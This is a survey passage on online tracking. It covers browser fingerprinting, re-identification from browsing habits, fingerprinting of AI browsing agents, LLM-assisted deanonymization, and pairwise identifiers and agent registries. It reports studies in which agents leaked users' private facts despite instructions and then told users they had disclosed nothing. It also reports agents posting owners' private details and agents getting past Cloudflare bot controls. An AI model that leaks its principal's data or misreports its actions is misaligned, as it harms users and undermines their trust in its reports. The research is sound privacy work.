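Gómez-Boix and colleagues conclude that a fingerprint is very unlikely to be unique, and hence to be useful for tracking, but their data support a weaker claim. On computers, only about 8% of fingerprints belonged to groups of more than 50 identical ones. Each of the rest matched at most 49 others among 1.8 million, which gives at least 15 bits of identifying information. Adding the visitor's city might be enough to single out many of these visitors. Many fingerprints that were not unique would probably have become unique if a single trait had changed. Mobile devices offered better protection, with about 59% of fingerprints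 in groups of more than 50, because so many people buy the same few models.

### Following a fingerprint as it changes

A tracker also has to recognise a browser after an update or a new setting changes its fingerprint. In *FP-Stalker*, Vastel, Laperdrix and colleagues (2018) studied this with 98,598 fingerprints from 1,905 browsers, collected over two years. Some traits lasted much longer than others, and the same trait could be stable for one person and change constantly for another.

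| Trait | How long it lasted in a typical browser | How long it lasted in the fastest-changing tenth |
|---|---|---|
| browser name and version | 40 days | 13 days or less |
| canvas picture | 290 days | 35 days or less |
| screen resolution | no change during the study | 3 days or less |
| preferred languages | no change during the study | 215 days or less |

A laptop's screen resolution, for example, may change whenever its owner plugs in a monitor.

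Vastel and colleagues wrote a program that compares each new fingerprint with those it already has. In the simpler version, two fingerprints can match only if they have the same operating system, type of browser and canvas picture, and the browser's version number has not gone down. The screen resolution and time zone may differ, but no more than two traits may change in total. If no earlier browser fits, or too many do, the program treats the fingerprint as that of a new browser. A slower version replaces some of these rules with a machine-learning model that estimates the probability that two fingerprints came from the same browser. According to *FP-STALKER*, the program could follow a browser for 54 days on average, and followed 26% of browsers for more than 100 days.

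The program worked less well when it had more fingerprints to search. Li and Cao (2020), in *Who Touched My Browser Fingerprint?*, collected 7.2 million fingerprints from 1.3 million browsers on a European website. Users logged in to the site, which let Li and Cao check which fingerprints came from the same browser. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of a program's matches that are right with the share of true matches it finds, and has a maximum of 1. When the number of stored fingerprints rose from 100,000 to a million, the simpler version's score fell from 0.86 to 0.76, even though Li and Cao counted a match as correct if the right browser was among the program's ten best guesses. Each search also took about ten times as long. The machine-learning version could not handle more than 300,000 fingerprints.

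Li and Cao also found that changes in a fingerprint can reveal information. One update to Samsung's browser added an emoji that also appeared in Chrome on the same phone, so a site could tell that the phone had both browsers. New fonts could show that someone had installed or updated Microsoft Office. Some changes are also predictable, which makes browsers easier to recognise after an update. If a new version of Firefox adds a font, a tracker can expect that font to appear in the fingerprints of older Firefox browsers once they update.

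### What sites use fingerprints for

Fingerprinting has become common. Crichton, Cranor and Christin (2025), in *Rethinking Fingerprinting*, cite studies that found it on 0.4% of the 10,000 most popular websites in 2013 and on over 10% of the top 100,000 in 2021. Researchers usually count fingerprinting scripts with crawlers, which load pages automatically and miss many of the scripts.

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Bilogrevic (2025), in *Beyond the Crawl*, compared the browser fingerprinting that people encounter with what a crawler detects. In the summer of 2024 they paid 30 people to visit 100 assigned websites each, and asked them to open login pages, accept cookie banners and solve the puzzles sites use to keep out bots. A browser extension recorded what the scripts on each page did. The researchers then sent a crawler to the 14,895 pages the participants had visited. The participants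 encountered fingerprinting on 471 of the 3,000 sites, and the crawler missed it on 211 of those, or 45%. The true number of sites that use fingerprinting may be higher, since the researchers counted only four well-known techniques and a fault in the extension hid some scripts from it.

To find out why the crawler had missed so many, Annamalai and colleagues visited 11 of the home pages themselves. Five checked for bots before they started fingerprinting, and four waited until the visitor accepted cookies. The researchers could not explain why the crawler had missed the other two.

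Finding a fingerprinting script on a site does not show what the site uses the fingerprint for. Banks and shops use fingerprints to detect fraud, and many sites use them to detect bots. In *The First Early Evidence of the Use of Browser Fingerprinting*, Liu, Dani and colleagues (2024) looked for evidence that fingerprints are used for tracking in online advertising. Their crawler visited websites about computers to build up the browsing history of someone interested in the subject. It then visited sites that auction advertising space inside the browser, where the researchers could read the bids. When they gave the browser a false fingerprint but left its cookies in place, recorded data-sharing events between companies fell from about 890 to 421, and the total number of traffic records fell by about two-thirds. The median bid fell by about a fifth, although the average rose.

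These results are good evidence that advertising companies respond to fingerprints, but weaker evidence that they use them to recognise people. Advertisers may instead pay different prices for different devices. A browser whose fingerprint no longer fits its cookies may also look fraudulent, and Liu and colleagues could not rule out that sites had identified their crawler as a bot. A tracker should need fingerprints most when it has no cookies, but when the researchers deleted the cookies, a false fingerprint reduced the traffic records by only 4% and did not reduce data sharing. They also looked for sites using fingerprints to restore deleted cookies, and found 378 suspicious cases but no proof.

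Brinkmann (2025) reported in *Google allows advertisers to fingerprint you for even better tracking* that Google changed its advertising policies to let advertisers use fingerprinting from 16 February 2025.

### Recognising people by the sites they visit

Cookies, IP addresses and browser fingerprints all change eventually. Each change leaves a tracker with two browsing histories that it may not be able to connect. Crichton and colleagues tested whether a tracker could reconnect the histories using people's browsing habits.

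Their main data came from a browser extension that a Japanese security company provided to customers, who had agreed to let it collect their browsing data for research. It recorded about 150,000 people a day between January 2019 and February 2021. They all used Internet Explorer on desktop or laptop computers, many of them probably at work. For each visit, the researchers kept only the time and the site's domain, which they replaced with a random number. They checked their results against two smaller collections of internet traffic from universities in Germany and Italy.

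For each person and day, the researchers counted visits to each of the 10,000 most popular sites, giving less weight to sites that nearly everyone uses. They trained a neural network on the days up to 1 October 2020, each labelled with the person whose browsing it recorded. They then gave it later days without labels, as if everyone's identifiers had changed on that date. For each of these days, the network ranked everyone in the group by how likely they were to have produced that day's browsing.

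The researchers measured lost anonymity as the share of the group that the network ranked as less likely than the right person. If that person came 5,000th out of 25,000, they had lost 80% of their anonymity. On average, people lost 78–85% within their first five requests, which typically took between 15 and 60 seconds. They lost more than 90% within 30 requests, or about 3.5 to 10 minutes, and over 95% within 100 to 250 requests.

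The 85% loss in the first minute is less alarming than it sounds, because it still leaves 3,750 candidates out of 25,000 people. Ruling out the other 21,250 takes only 2.7 bits of information, less than a star sign provides. The tracker also doesn't know how far down the ranking the right person is, so it can't be sure it hasn't ruled that person out.

Accuracy also varied widely from day to day. Given a full day of browsing and 150,000 candidates, the network ranked the right person about 8,000th on average, but in the top ten on more than 55% of days. Days with almost no identifying information raised the average. Most people stayed anonymous on at least one day. People were harder to identify when they visited a wide variety of popular sites, and easier when they kept returning to sites that few others used.

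Identifying the exact person was harder. With one day of browsing and 150,000 people, the network's F1 score was about 0.4. Combining several days of each person's browsing gave much better results. For a group of 25,000, the score reached 0.82 with 50 days of browsing, and the network identified the right person in 71.5% of cases. Most of this improvement came from the first ten days.

A tracker doesn't need a long or recent history either. With only one earlier day of a person's browsing, the network could remove 84–95% of their anonymity, and 15 to 25 days brought its score close to the maximum. Habits also changed slowly. In a test with 25,000 regular users, a gap of 540 days between the two histories reduced the score from 0.57 to 0.34, which is still far better than guessing.

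### Combining habits with browser fingerprints

Crichton and colleagues then considered a tracker that uses both methods. They took their figures for browser fingerprints from a study by Andriamilanto and others, whose program compared 262 traits and misjudged only 0.61% of pairs. Even a low error rate produces many false matches in a large group, as in the search for one smart card among many. With 25,000 users, the program would produce 78 false matches for every true one.

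A tracker can reduce these errors by using browsing habits to select the most likely candidates and comparing fingerprints only among them. The best shortlist contained about 53 people when the tracker had seen little browsing, and 13 once it had seen more. For 100,000 people and several days of browsing, combining habits with fingerprints gave an F1 score of 0.869, compared with about 0.67 for habits alone. Browser fingerprints alone scored below 0.1 with as few as 10,000 people.

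The score of 0.869 was calculated rather than measured, because none of the data contained both the browsing histories and the browser fingerprints of the same people. The calculation assumes the two are independent. If people who choose the same browser also tend to visit similar sites, the true score would be lower.

Two other studies, which used smaller groups, also suggest that browsing habits are distinctive. Bird, Segall and Lopatka (2020) examined two weeks of browsing by about 52,000 Firefox users, and the technology magazine Input reported their finding that 99% of the profiles were unique. A unique profile can still be hard to recognise a week later. According to Crichton and colleagues, Bird and colleagues tried to match 19,263 of these users across two weeks and succeeded with about half.

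*Browsing behavior exposes identities on the Web* (2025) draws on about 9 million website visits by 2,148 people in Germany. It reports that 95% of them could be identified from their four most visited domains alone, and that 80% could be recognised from one period to the next. Picking one person out of 2,148 takes only about 11 bits of information. In a country of millions, more people would share the same top four domains.

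### Which defences browsing habits defeat

One defence is to make browsers look alike. Tor Browser, which hides its users' IP addresses by sending their traffic through several relays, also tries to give all its users the same fingerprint. But websites need some of the traits that a browser would have to hide. PITG describes the complaints that follow when a browser stops sites from detecting a preference for dark mode.

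Developers can also overlook a trait that identifies a browser. *We found a stable Firefox identifier linking all your private Tor identities* describes one such case, discovered by Fingerprint, a company that sells fingerprinting. Websites can store small databases in a browser and ask for a list of them. In Firefox's private mode, and in browsers based on Firefox, the order of that list depended on the browser's internal storage, which gave sites a stable identifier.

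Other tools add noise, for example by changing a few pixels of the canvas picture. The noise has to vary, because constant noise becomes a new identifier. Vastel (2019), in a doctoral thesis, tested seven tools that protect against fingerprinting and found that a site could detect all of them. A false fingerprint often contains contradictions, such as a browser that reports running on a Mac but has Windows fonts. Vastel, Laperdrix and colleagues (2018), in *Fp-Scanner*, warn that trackers could detect these tools and target the people who use them. A tool with few users may therefore make those users easier to recognise, as Google's shortened Wi-Fi messages did for its phones.

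A browser can also block fingerprinting scripts, either by using a list of known scripts, which somebody has to keep up to date, or by watching for suspicious behaviour. A script may already have sent the fingerprint by the time the browser notices suspicious behaviour. Blocking can break websites, and it does not hide the headers the browser sends with each request.

Trackers can use browsing habits to get around both uniform fingerprints and noise. These defences make it harder to link two visits through the device, but they don't change which sites a person visits. If a tracker can follow someone for even a few minutes under a temporary identifier, it may be able to use their habits to link that identifier to an older one. Habits can also link a person's visits after they delete cookies or get a new IP address.

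Blocking scripts works better, because an advertising network doesn't learn about a visit if its script never loads. But it doesn't stop an internet provider from seeing which sites a person visits, because the provider carries all the traffic. A virtual private network (VPN) hides the sites from the internet provider, but the company that runs the VPN can see them.

Crichton and colleagues suggest changing identifiers more often, so that a tracker sees less browsing under each one. The changes would have to be very frequent, because in an earlier study of 3,600 people by Herrmann and others, one minute of browsing was enough to identify the right person 34% of the time. It would also help if many people changed identifiers at the same moment. Another suggestion is for browsers to visit a few obscure sites at random, which would add false interests to the person's profile, but Crichton and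 colleagues did not test this.

### Who can see enough of a person's browsing

Matching people by the sites they visit works only for an observer who can see them visit many sites. Crichton and colleagues have in mind advertising networks, internet providers and the companies that run DNS resolvers, which look up the IP addresses of websites. Bird and colleagues found that many companies can see enough of people's browsing to do this. *Mozilla study reaffirms that internet history can be used for "reidentification"*, an article by Private Internet Access, which sells VPNs, names Google and Facebook among them.

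Such an observer doesn't have to see all of a person's browsing. Crichton and colleagues gained only a little accuracy when they increased the number of sites from 10,000 to 100,000, and the German study found that people remained identifiable when a tracker saw only a limited set of domains. But a clinic that sees only visits to its own website has no list of sites to compare, so it would have to rely on what visitors do there, such as how they type, scroll and move the mouse. None of these studies measured that behavior.

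Real trackers would also face difficulties that the experiments left out. Everyone in Crichton and colleagues' tests had appeared in the earlier data, but a real tracker constantly encounters new people and may wrongly match them to old profiles. The researchers also excluded days with fewer than five requests and did not try to follow anyone from a computer to a phone. However, as with Wi-Fi addresses, a real tracker could rule out anyone whose old identifier was still in use.

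An advertising network with scripts on the airline's, the clinic's and the recruiter's sites would see the traveller visit three domains, probably too few to recognise anyone. If it also had scripts on the news sites, shops and forums the traveller visits every week, it might link the visit to the clinic's site to the rest of the traveller's browsing, even after the traveller deleted all cookies.

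## What an agent's own behaviour gives away

Two studies from 2026 found that a website can identify which AI product is visiting from how it types, scrolls and moves the mouse. Neither tested whether the same behaviour also reveals whose agent it is. Other research suggests that an agent's choices and the sites it contacts can reveal a lot about its principal.

### How agents browse

In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) studied seven agents: OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Meta's Manus, and the open-source Browser Use and Skyvern. They built a website where visitors could book a flight, shop or reply in a forum. They gave each visitor a separate address on the site, so they always knew who had produced each record. Each agent made 1,000 visits, divided among the three tasks, and 56 students provided 546 sessions on their own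 computers.

The researchers turned each visit into 418 values describing the browser and 50 describing the visitor's behaviour. They trained a program on 80% of the visits, and it sorted the rest into eight groups, one for each agent and one for people. Its F1 score was 0.82 with the browser values alone and 0.999 with the behaviour values alone. With both sets, it made no mistakes.

The browser values did worse because they mostly described the computer an agent ran on. Five of the agents run on the user's machine, and the researchers tested these on the same three computers. On the Mac, Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome had the same fingerprint. The program attributed that fingerprint to Atlas, which had produced it most often, and so mislabelled many visits by the other two.

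Outside the laboratory, the same weakness could be a privacy problem. An agent on the traveller's laptop presents the laptop's browser fingerprint, which reveals little about the product but may help a site recognise the traveller. An agent that runs on its operator's servers reveals more about the product and less about the user. Manus, for example, had the same fingerprint on 96.6% of its visits, so a site would struggle to tell Manus users apart by their browsers.

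Behaviour worked better because each product has its own code for controlling the browser. The differences were clearest in how the agents entered text.

| Agent | How it fills in a text field | Time between keys | Time each key stays down |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | pastes with Ctrl+V, even when it reports that it is on a Mac | – | 67 ms, for the shortcut |
| Atlas | triggers a paste without using keys | – | – |
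| Comet | triggers a paste, on Windows after selecting everything with Ctrl+A | – | 3 ms, for the shortcut |
| Claude for Chrome | changes the field directly, but types if the user insists | under 1 ms | under 1 ms |
| Browser Use | types | 5.3 ms | 10.2 ms |
| Skyvern | inserts all but the last 20 characters, then types those | 9.5 ms | 11.3 ms |
| Manus | types | 1.4 ms | 52.9 ms |

People typed much more slowly and far less regularly, and they often pressed one key before releasing the last. They also moved the mouse continuously, while every agent's pointer appeared where it was about to click. All seven agents scrolled in jumps. Manus and Skyvern tended to jump straight to the part of the page they needed, probably because they read the page's underlying code. Others scrolled down in several steps, as a program would if it had to examine a new screenshot after each one.

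In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used four layers of signals, including some that a server receives before a visitor does anything on the page. They ran six agents 30 times each: AutoGen, Browser Use, Skyvern, and agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. For comparison, they recorded 30 people and three conventional web crawlers.

| Layer | What stood out | Accuracy of this layer alone |
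|---|---|---|
| timing of requests | OpenAI's agent sent short bursts with long pauses between them | 85.7% |
| how the browser sets up encryption | Browser Use and Skyvern listed their preferred ciphers in a different order from the other four | 76.7% |
| request headers | 89% of Browser Use's requests combined headers in a way no real browser does | 82.0% |
| behaviour on the page | only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked a button that appeared when the pointer passed over a panel | 100% |

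All four layers together also gave 100%, although the researchers left crawlers out of that test because crawlers produce no behaviour on a page. The agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had almost the same encryption settings and headers, and the program never recognised Google's agent from either of those layers alone. Behaviour separated the three easily, but it takes time to observe. After only three requests, the program had to rely mostly on the network signals, and its F1 score was just above 0.6.

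### How far the results carry over to the open web

Both programs chose from a short list of known visitors, so they could only have assigned an agent from outside that list to the wrong group. They were also trained on the same pages and instructions used in the test. When Wang and colleagues trained their program on two tasks and tested it on the third, the score for behaviour alone fell from 0.999 to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding the browser values raised it to at least 0.93, but the agents' values came from the same few machines in training and testing, so they would probably help less with agents on strangers' laptops.

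Kang and colleagues had all their human participants use one of the researchers' laptops, so that the server would not log people's own network addresses. The program may therefore have partly learned to recognise a laptop when it seemed to recognise people by their encryption settings and headers.

The two studies also disagree about some of the same products. Wang and colleagues saw Skyvern type the last 20 characters of a text, and found the matching instruction in its source code. Kang and colleagues recorded no keystrokes from Skyvern when it filled in a form. They also measured mouse movements from Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents, though in different versions from those in the other study. A program trained to recognise agents from one study's data would therefore have made mistakes on the other's, even though nobody was trying to deceive it. An operator could make recognition harder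 still by adding random delays and curved mouse movements, but neither study tested a disguised agent.

For a real website, the most serious mistake would be to take a person for an agent, since people are the visitors its operator least wants to turn away. The program in *FP-Agent* made no such mistakes on roughly 109 human sessions. But a program that misjudged 1% of human sessions would still have about a one-in-three chance of making no errors in 109, and on a site with a million human visits a day it would misclassify 10,000 of them as visits by agents.

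Wang and colleagues also turned on both of the controls against AI bots in Cloudflare's free plan and sent the seven agents to their site again. Only Manus failed to get through. It is listed in Cloudflare's public directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognised it because it had identified itself. The other six completed their tasks, although Cloudflare blocked some requests that their operators' servers made separately. This is good evidence that a widely used defence misses agents that don't identify themselves, but weaker evidence that *FP-Agent* would do better in Cloudflare's place. *FP-Agent* had about 800 practice visits from each agent to learn from and did not have to deal with all the other traffic that Cloudflare handles. Cloudflare's paid services may also catch more agents than its free plan.

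### A product is not a principal

Neither study tried to identify an agent's user, although one is titled *Whose Agent Are You?*. The researchers made all the visits themselves and gave every run of a task the same instructions, so there were no separate users to tell apart. The near-perfect scores are therefore evidence only about recognising products, not instances or principals.

Knowing the product narrows the search only a little. Singling out one agent among a million takes about 20 bits of identifying information. If seven products are equally common, learning which one is visiting gives log₂(7), or about 2.8 bits, which leaves about 143,000 candidates. A very popular product would give even less. But someone who writes their own agent or heavily modifies an open-source one can be recognised by how it types, if nobody else's agent types the same way.

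For everyone else, shared software offers some protection. Typing rhythm and mouse movements can identify individuals, as Kang and colleagues note, but these signals disappear when an agent fills in the form. If the traveller's assistant writes to the clinic, the clinic sees the assistant's typing, which is the same for all its users.

He et al., whose Chinese identity system keeps principals' names from services, concede that an agent can still expose its principal by booking one household's appointments or trading one firm's stock. They write that no identity system can prevent this. The agent's choices may identify its principal even if it never states a private fact.

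### Choices that reveal private facts

*AGENTTELL* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. At the start of each session, the user told the agent, "Don't tell any website about my other accounts or my personal details." The agent then did a task on one website that required it to read a record about the user, such as a list of trade union members. Next, it did an unrelated task on a second website, such as registering for a community event. The second site offered a separate option for each of several organisations, including the user's union, and a general option that worked equally well and revealed nothing.

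The researchers wrote 100 such tasks, covering 20 kinds of private fact, and ran 9,760 sessions with six AI models that all controlled the browser through Browser Use. In the 7,630 sessions where the agent had read the private fact, it chose the matching option 61.1% of the time and the general option 31.2% of the time. Agents that went directly to the second site, without reading anything about the user, chose the general option 87.2% of the time.

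An agent might also have matched the fact by chance, for instance because it favoured one option or always clicked the first. To rule this out, the researchers gave the agents each possible fact in turn and shuffled the options. Agents picked a given option in 61.1% of sessions when it matched what they had read and in 1.2% when another option did, so the fact must have influenced the choice.

Some facts leaked far more than others. The researchers measured how much more often, in percentage points, an agent chose an option after reading the fact than without having read it. The difference averaged 83 points for personal attributes, account settings and links to particular documents, and was between 54 and 58 for affiliations, reading interests and credit relationships. It was at most 14 for the names of banks, health providers and other services where the user had an account, because agents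 usually recognised those as accounts they should not mention.

Recognising the danger didn't reliably prevent a leak. In 1,383 sessions, the agent wrote before reaching the second site that it must not share what it had learned, but it revealed the fact anyway in 56.7% of them. After 34.5% of all leaks, the agent told the user that it had disclosed no personal details.

These numbers come from simple, invented websites that offered an option for every possible secret, which real sites seldom do. The agents also kept their full history from the first site when they went to the second. Leaks were less than half as common when the first task did not require the private fact, and in those cases agents rarely wrote the fact down. An agent that remembered only what its next task required might therefore leak less.

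A single leak usually reveals an attribute rather than an identity. The scenarios had on average about four possible facts each, so one leak would give about 2 bits if the four were equally common. But an agent that runs errands all week makes many choices that could leak something. If the traveller's assistant has read a letter from the clinic and then opens the airline's help page for passengers with that illness, the airline learns about the illness, which the traveller most wanted to keep from it, even if the assistant uses a new key for the airline.

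### Agents that resemble their owners

An agent with a long memory may also take on its owner's interests and manner. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for this on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. The agents run on OpenClaw, software that people install on their own computers and can use for personal tasks, so an agent may have read its owner's files and messages before it posts. Each agent on Moltbook links publicly to its owner's X account.

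The researchers compared 10,659 agents with their owners on 43 measures of the topics, values, emotions and style of their writing. Agents resembled their owners more than they resembled randomly chosen people, even when the owners had written no public description for them. Agents that resembled their owners in one respect tended to do so in others, which suggests that the likeness came from everyday use rather than from a particular instruction. However, the researchers could not see the agents' private configuration files, so some owners may have asked for the likeness.

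34.6% of the agents had posted private information about their owners, including details about their work, health and finances. Agents that resembled their owners more were slightly more likely to do this.

Moltbook is the best evidence so far that memory makes copies of one program differ. But a resemblance between agents and their owners across thousands of pairs can still be far too weak to identify one owner. Luo and colleagues did not report how often someone could match an agent to the right person without the public link. They also studied posts from a social network's first week, whereas an agent that fills in an airline's booking form writes very little that could reveal its owner.

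### What the network sees

*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentPrint, a system that an internet provider could use to identify which agent a person is using from only the size and timing of the encrypted traffic. An agent that draws a picture, for example, sends some text, pauses, and then produces a large burst of data. AgentPrint distinguished 50 specialised agents with an F1 score of 0.866.

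The system then guessed people's occupations from the agents they used, since a programmer and a doctor need different ones. It sorted occupations into 12 categories and made three guesses per person. If the categories were equally common, one of the three would be right by chance a quarter of the time. One of the guesses was right for 73.9% of 3,306 simulated users in jobs where AI is most useful, 58.9% of simulated users across all 923 occupations in the data, and 69.1% of 49 real people. The method depends on people using many specialised agents, so it would have much less information about someone who uses one general assistant for everything.

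Jeong and colleagues, whose research agents contacted dozens of websites for every question, also inferred personal traits from the list of sites. They took 50 invented people, each with 32 known traits, from an existing dataset and gave an agent a simulated week of questions from each person. They then tested the inference on 35 of these people. An observer could typically infer 6 to 10 traits with good accuracy after three sessions, and 12 to 14 after seven. Health insurance scored highest, at 0.98 out of 1, followed by military service at 0.90 and employment at 0.88.

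These scores probably overstate the danger to real people. The researchers chose five traits for each invented person and had an AI model write questions that reflected them, so the questions contained clues by design. The observer often inferred some of the other traits too, though less accurately. Some traits are also easy to guess, because most Americans have health insurance and few have served in the military.

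Jeong and colleagues also found that much of the exposure was unnecessary. When they cut the number of sites an agent used by 90%, the quality of its reports hardly changed, but an observer was much worse at reconstructing the user's question. Running a decoy question alongside each real one reduced the observer's accuracy in inferring occupational traits by about a quarter, but had no effect for behavioural traits.

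In both studies, the observer already knew which sessions belonged to the same person, as an internet provider normally does. The results therefore concern profiling someone the observer can already follow, and don't show whether it could find the same person again under a new address.

### From a record to a name

A profile becomes more dangerous if someone can attach a name to it, and AI has made this much easier. For *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed the LinkedIn links and other direct identifiers from the profiles of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News. An AI agent with web search then correctly named 226 of them (67%), and was right nine times out of ten when it gave a name. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who publish a link to their LinkedIn page are probably easier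 to find than those who hide.

In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (March 2026), Ko, Jeong and colleagues tried the same thing on records that people leave without meaning to describe themselves. They began with film ratings that Netflix had released without names, which researchers had matched to individuals in 2008 with a purpose-built method. Ko and colleagues gave an AI agent two of a person's ratings, with slightly wrong dates and sometimes a wrong score, and asked it to find that person among 1,000. GPT-5 succeeded 79.2% of the time, while the 2008 method succeeded 56.0% of the time and Claude 4.5 did no better than that. With eight ratings, the agents and the 2008 method all succeeded at least 97% of the time.

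The other tests had no list of candidates, so the agent had to search the web. From 40 search histories that AOL released in 2006, it found 10 people whose identities the researchers could confirm. It also named 6 scientists from redacted interviews about how they use AI. From 30 ChatGPT conversations with names and addresses removed, it identified only one person. The researchers could check this because the conversations came from a group of at most 12 people they knew. These counts are not success rates for ordinary users, because the researchers chose histories and conversations that looked revealing.

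A company might even link people's records without intending to. In another test, Ko and colleagues gave AI agents two small tables of invented customers, one with names removed, and asked an ordinary business question. Only one customer was in both tables. Claude 4.5 pointed out the match unasked in 70 to 80% of cases, and GPT-5 did so in at most 25%. Telling the agents to protect privacy nearly stopped this but made their work somewhat worse. Real logs are much larger and messier than tables of ten rows, but an airline that asked an AI to look for patterns in its own and a partner's logs could get names it hadn't requested.

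### Do results about people apply to agents?

The people in those records all made their own choices and mostly wrote their own words. An agent that works for someone passes on some of those choices and words and replaces the rest. Results that depend on what people want should carry over best to agents. If an agent orders the films its principal asks for, the list reveals as much as if the principal had ordered them directly. Results that depend on how people physically use a computer carry over worst, because the agent does the typing.

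Browsing habits fall somewhere in between. Crichton and colleagues recognised people largely by the less popular sites they kept returning to. A research agent chooses most of its sites to suit the question, so two people who ask the same thing may leave similar trails, and one person's trails may vary widely with the topic. In Kang and colleagues' tests, Browser Use also behaved quite differently across sessions with identical instructions, which would make any single copy harder to recognise.

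Standing tasks, by contrast, make an agent easier to identify. Suppose the traveller asks the assistant to check the clinic for cancelled appointments every morning and look for new vacancies in the same city. A person would do this irregularly and give up after a while, whereas the assistant may send the same requests at the same minute for months. If a million agents each had one daily task, and the starting times were spread evenly over the day's 1,440 minutes, the time alone would provide up to 10.5 bits of identifying information. The time and the product together would reduce a million candidates to about 100. Real starting times would cluster at round hours, so a task set for 8:00 would identify an agent less precisely than one set for 8:17. An operator could remove most of this information by starting tasks at random times.

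An agent with no memory that handles one-off errands is probably harder to recognise than a person, because it shares much of its behaviour with every other copy. An agent that has worked for the same person for a year, knows their preferences and repeats their routines could be easier to recognise. These are inferences from indirect evidence, since none of the studies compared the two.

None of them linked instances across a change of identifier either. The nearest is a test in which Lermen and colleagues split people's Reddit histories by date and had AI match the earlier half to the later one, but people had written those posts themselves. To settle the question for agents, researchers would have to give many people the same product for several weeks, replace all the identifiers on one day, and measure how often an observer could match the records from before and after. They would need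 to do this separately for an observer who sees one site and an observer who sees many. The clinic sees a few requests a week and a bot-filtering company may see thousands, so the same new key could hide the traveller from the clinic but not from the company.

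## Pairwise identifiers and anonymous credentials

An agent's pairwise identifier is different at each service but stays the same between visits, so a service can recognise a returning agent without receiving an identifier that any other service holds. An anonymous credential lets an agent prove that somebody has approved it without showing a lasting identifier. Both methods control only what the agent deliberately sends, so an observer may still recognise the agent by its behaviour.

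### Deriving an identifier for each service

An operator could give each customer a random number for every service and keep them all in a table. It is simpler to calculate them:

identifier = HMAC(secret key, customer number, service's domain)

HMAC is a standard method of hashing data together with a secret key. For the traveller, the result might begin 7f3a at the airline and c09e at the clinic. The airline gets the same value on every visit, so the operator doesn't have to store it. Without the key, nobody can recover the customer number or tell that the two values belong to the same person. Windows calculates a separate Wi-Fi address for each network in much the same way.

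The airline can use its own identifier for the traveller's agent to remember a preferred seat, limit the number of searches, keep a record of unpaid bookings and ban the agent. But if the airline and the clinic compare their lists of identifiers, they will find none in common. They can still match other information that both have received, such as a name, an email address or an unusual browser fingerprint.

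Pairwise identifiers also make it harder for services to warn each other. If a faulty agent posts spam on ten forums, each forum receives a different identifier, and an eleventh cannot look up the agent's record on the other ten. The operator can still connect the complaints by hashing each customer number with the forum's domain until a result matches the identifier that forum reported. Checking a million customers this way would take an ordinary computer about a second.

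The reach of a ban depends on what the operator puts into the hash. If the operator uses an instance number, a banned customer can start a new copy and return. If it uses a customer number, the ban covers all the agents that person runs through the operator, but the airline could then tell that the traveller's private assistant and work assistant have the same principal. The traveller could still avoid the ban by switching to another operator, which would have a different key.

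Whoever holds the key can calculate every identifier. *The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* (Palakodety, 2025) proposes that people generate their own identifiers instead. The paper is about numbers that people keep for life, such as US Social Security numbers, but the method would also work for agents. A person generates a set of identifiers, either at random or from a secret, and registers a single hash of the whole set. When a service asks for an identifier, the person picks one and adds a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that the identifier belongs to a registered set without revealing which set.

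No company then has a table showing which identifiers belong together. But people choose whether to reuse an identifier, so someone the airline has banned could come back with another from the same set. To prevent this, whoever keeps the register would have to block the whole set, which would shut the person out of every service that relies on that register.

### A registry of pairwise identifiers

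Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a system in which a third party keeps the register and knows who is responsible for each agent. The paper came out of a workshop in August 2026, where 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies, regulators and industry discussed what it will take to make agents accountable. Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Hendrycks and Wu work for the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation.

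To get a pairwise identifier, an agent must register and name its principal. Hadfield and colleagues compare the identifier to a licence plate, which means little to a passer-by but lets an injured party trace the car's owner through a registry. The registry can also hold an "agent profile", which lists:

- the AI models behind the agent, the tests they have undergone and the company that provides the agent
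- the principal's identity
- what the agent has permission to do, and who gave that permission
- other details that matter in a particular industry, such as what the agent is trying to achieve

Each service can ignore identity, confirm only that the identifier exists, or ask for particular parts of the profile. A clinic answering a general question might check nothing, while a bank might want to see who authorised a large transfer. Hadfield and colleagues expect stricter requirements for agents that open bank accounts, rent AI chips or synthesise biological materials. A neutral third party could hold the most sensitive data and release it only through a legal process after an agent has caused harm. Hadfield and colleagues think companies could start with existing and proposed standards, without a new law or government body.

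The licence-plate comparison explains tracing, but a car shows the same plate to everyone, so anyone with enough cameras can follow it. Under this proposal, the airline and the clinic would see different identifiers for the same agent. The registry could still match them, because it must know which principal is behind each identifier. It could also learn when the agent uses a service, because a service that queries the registry about an identifier reveals that it has just dealt with that agent.

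To prevent these enquiries, the agent could carry a signed statement from the registry that its identifier is valid for the next day. The airline could check the signature without contacting anyone. The registry could still link every identifier it had issued, but it would no longer receive a record of each visit.

The profile could also undo the protection by making the agent recognisable. The airline and the clinic might both ask which models an agent uses and what it has permission to do. If one agent in 1,000 would give the same answer as the traveller's agent to each question, and the answers are independent, the two together provide about 20 bits of identifying information, enough to single out one agent among a million. A profile that gives the agent's goal as "arrange treatment and a job interview in Lisbon" would be even worse.

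He and colleagues describe a Chinese system that divides the registry's information between two agencies. When someone registers, the police ministry checks their identity and gives the State Information Center a pairwise reference for that person. Other organisations receive different references, so they cannot use theirs to match records with the State Information Center. But the Center's reference stays the same for all the agents the person links to it. As He and colleagues acknowledge, the Center can therefore build a profile of one person's agents without knowing the person's name.

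Each agent also gets a public address valid nationwide. If an agent shows this address to both the airline and the clinic, the two services share an identifier for it, even though neither knows the principal. The traveller could register a separate agent for each errand, which would hide the connection from the services but not from the State Information Center.

### How often an agent identifies itself

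Even at one service, an agent does not have to identify itself for everything it does. He and colleagues use the term "accountability surface" for the actions that leave a verified record of the agent's identity. Suppose the traveller's assistant makes eight fare searches on each of five evenings, then books a flight on the sixth.

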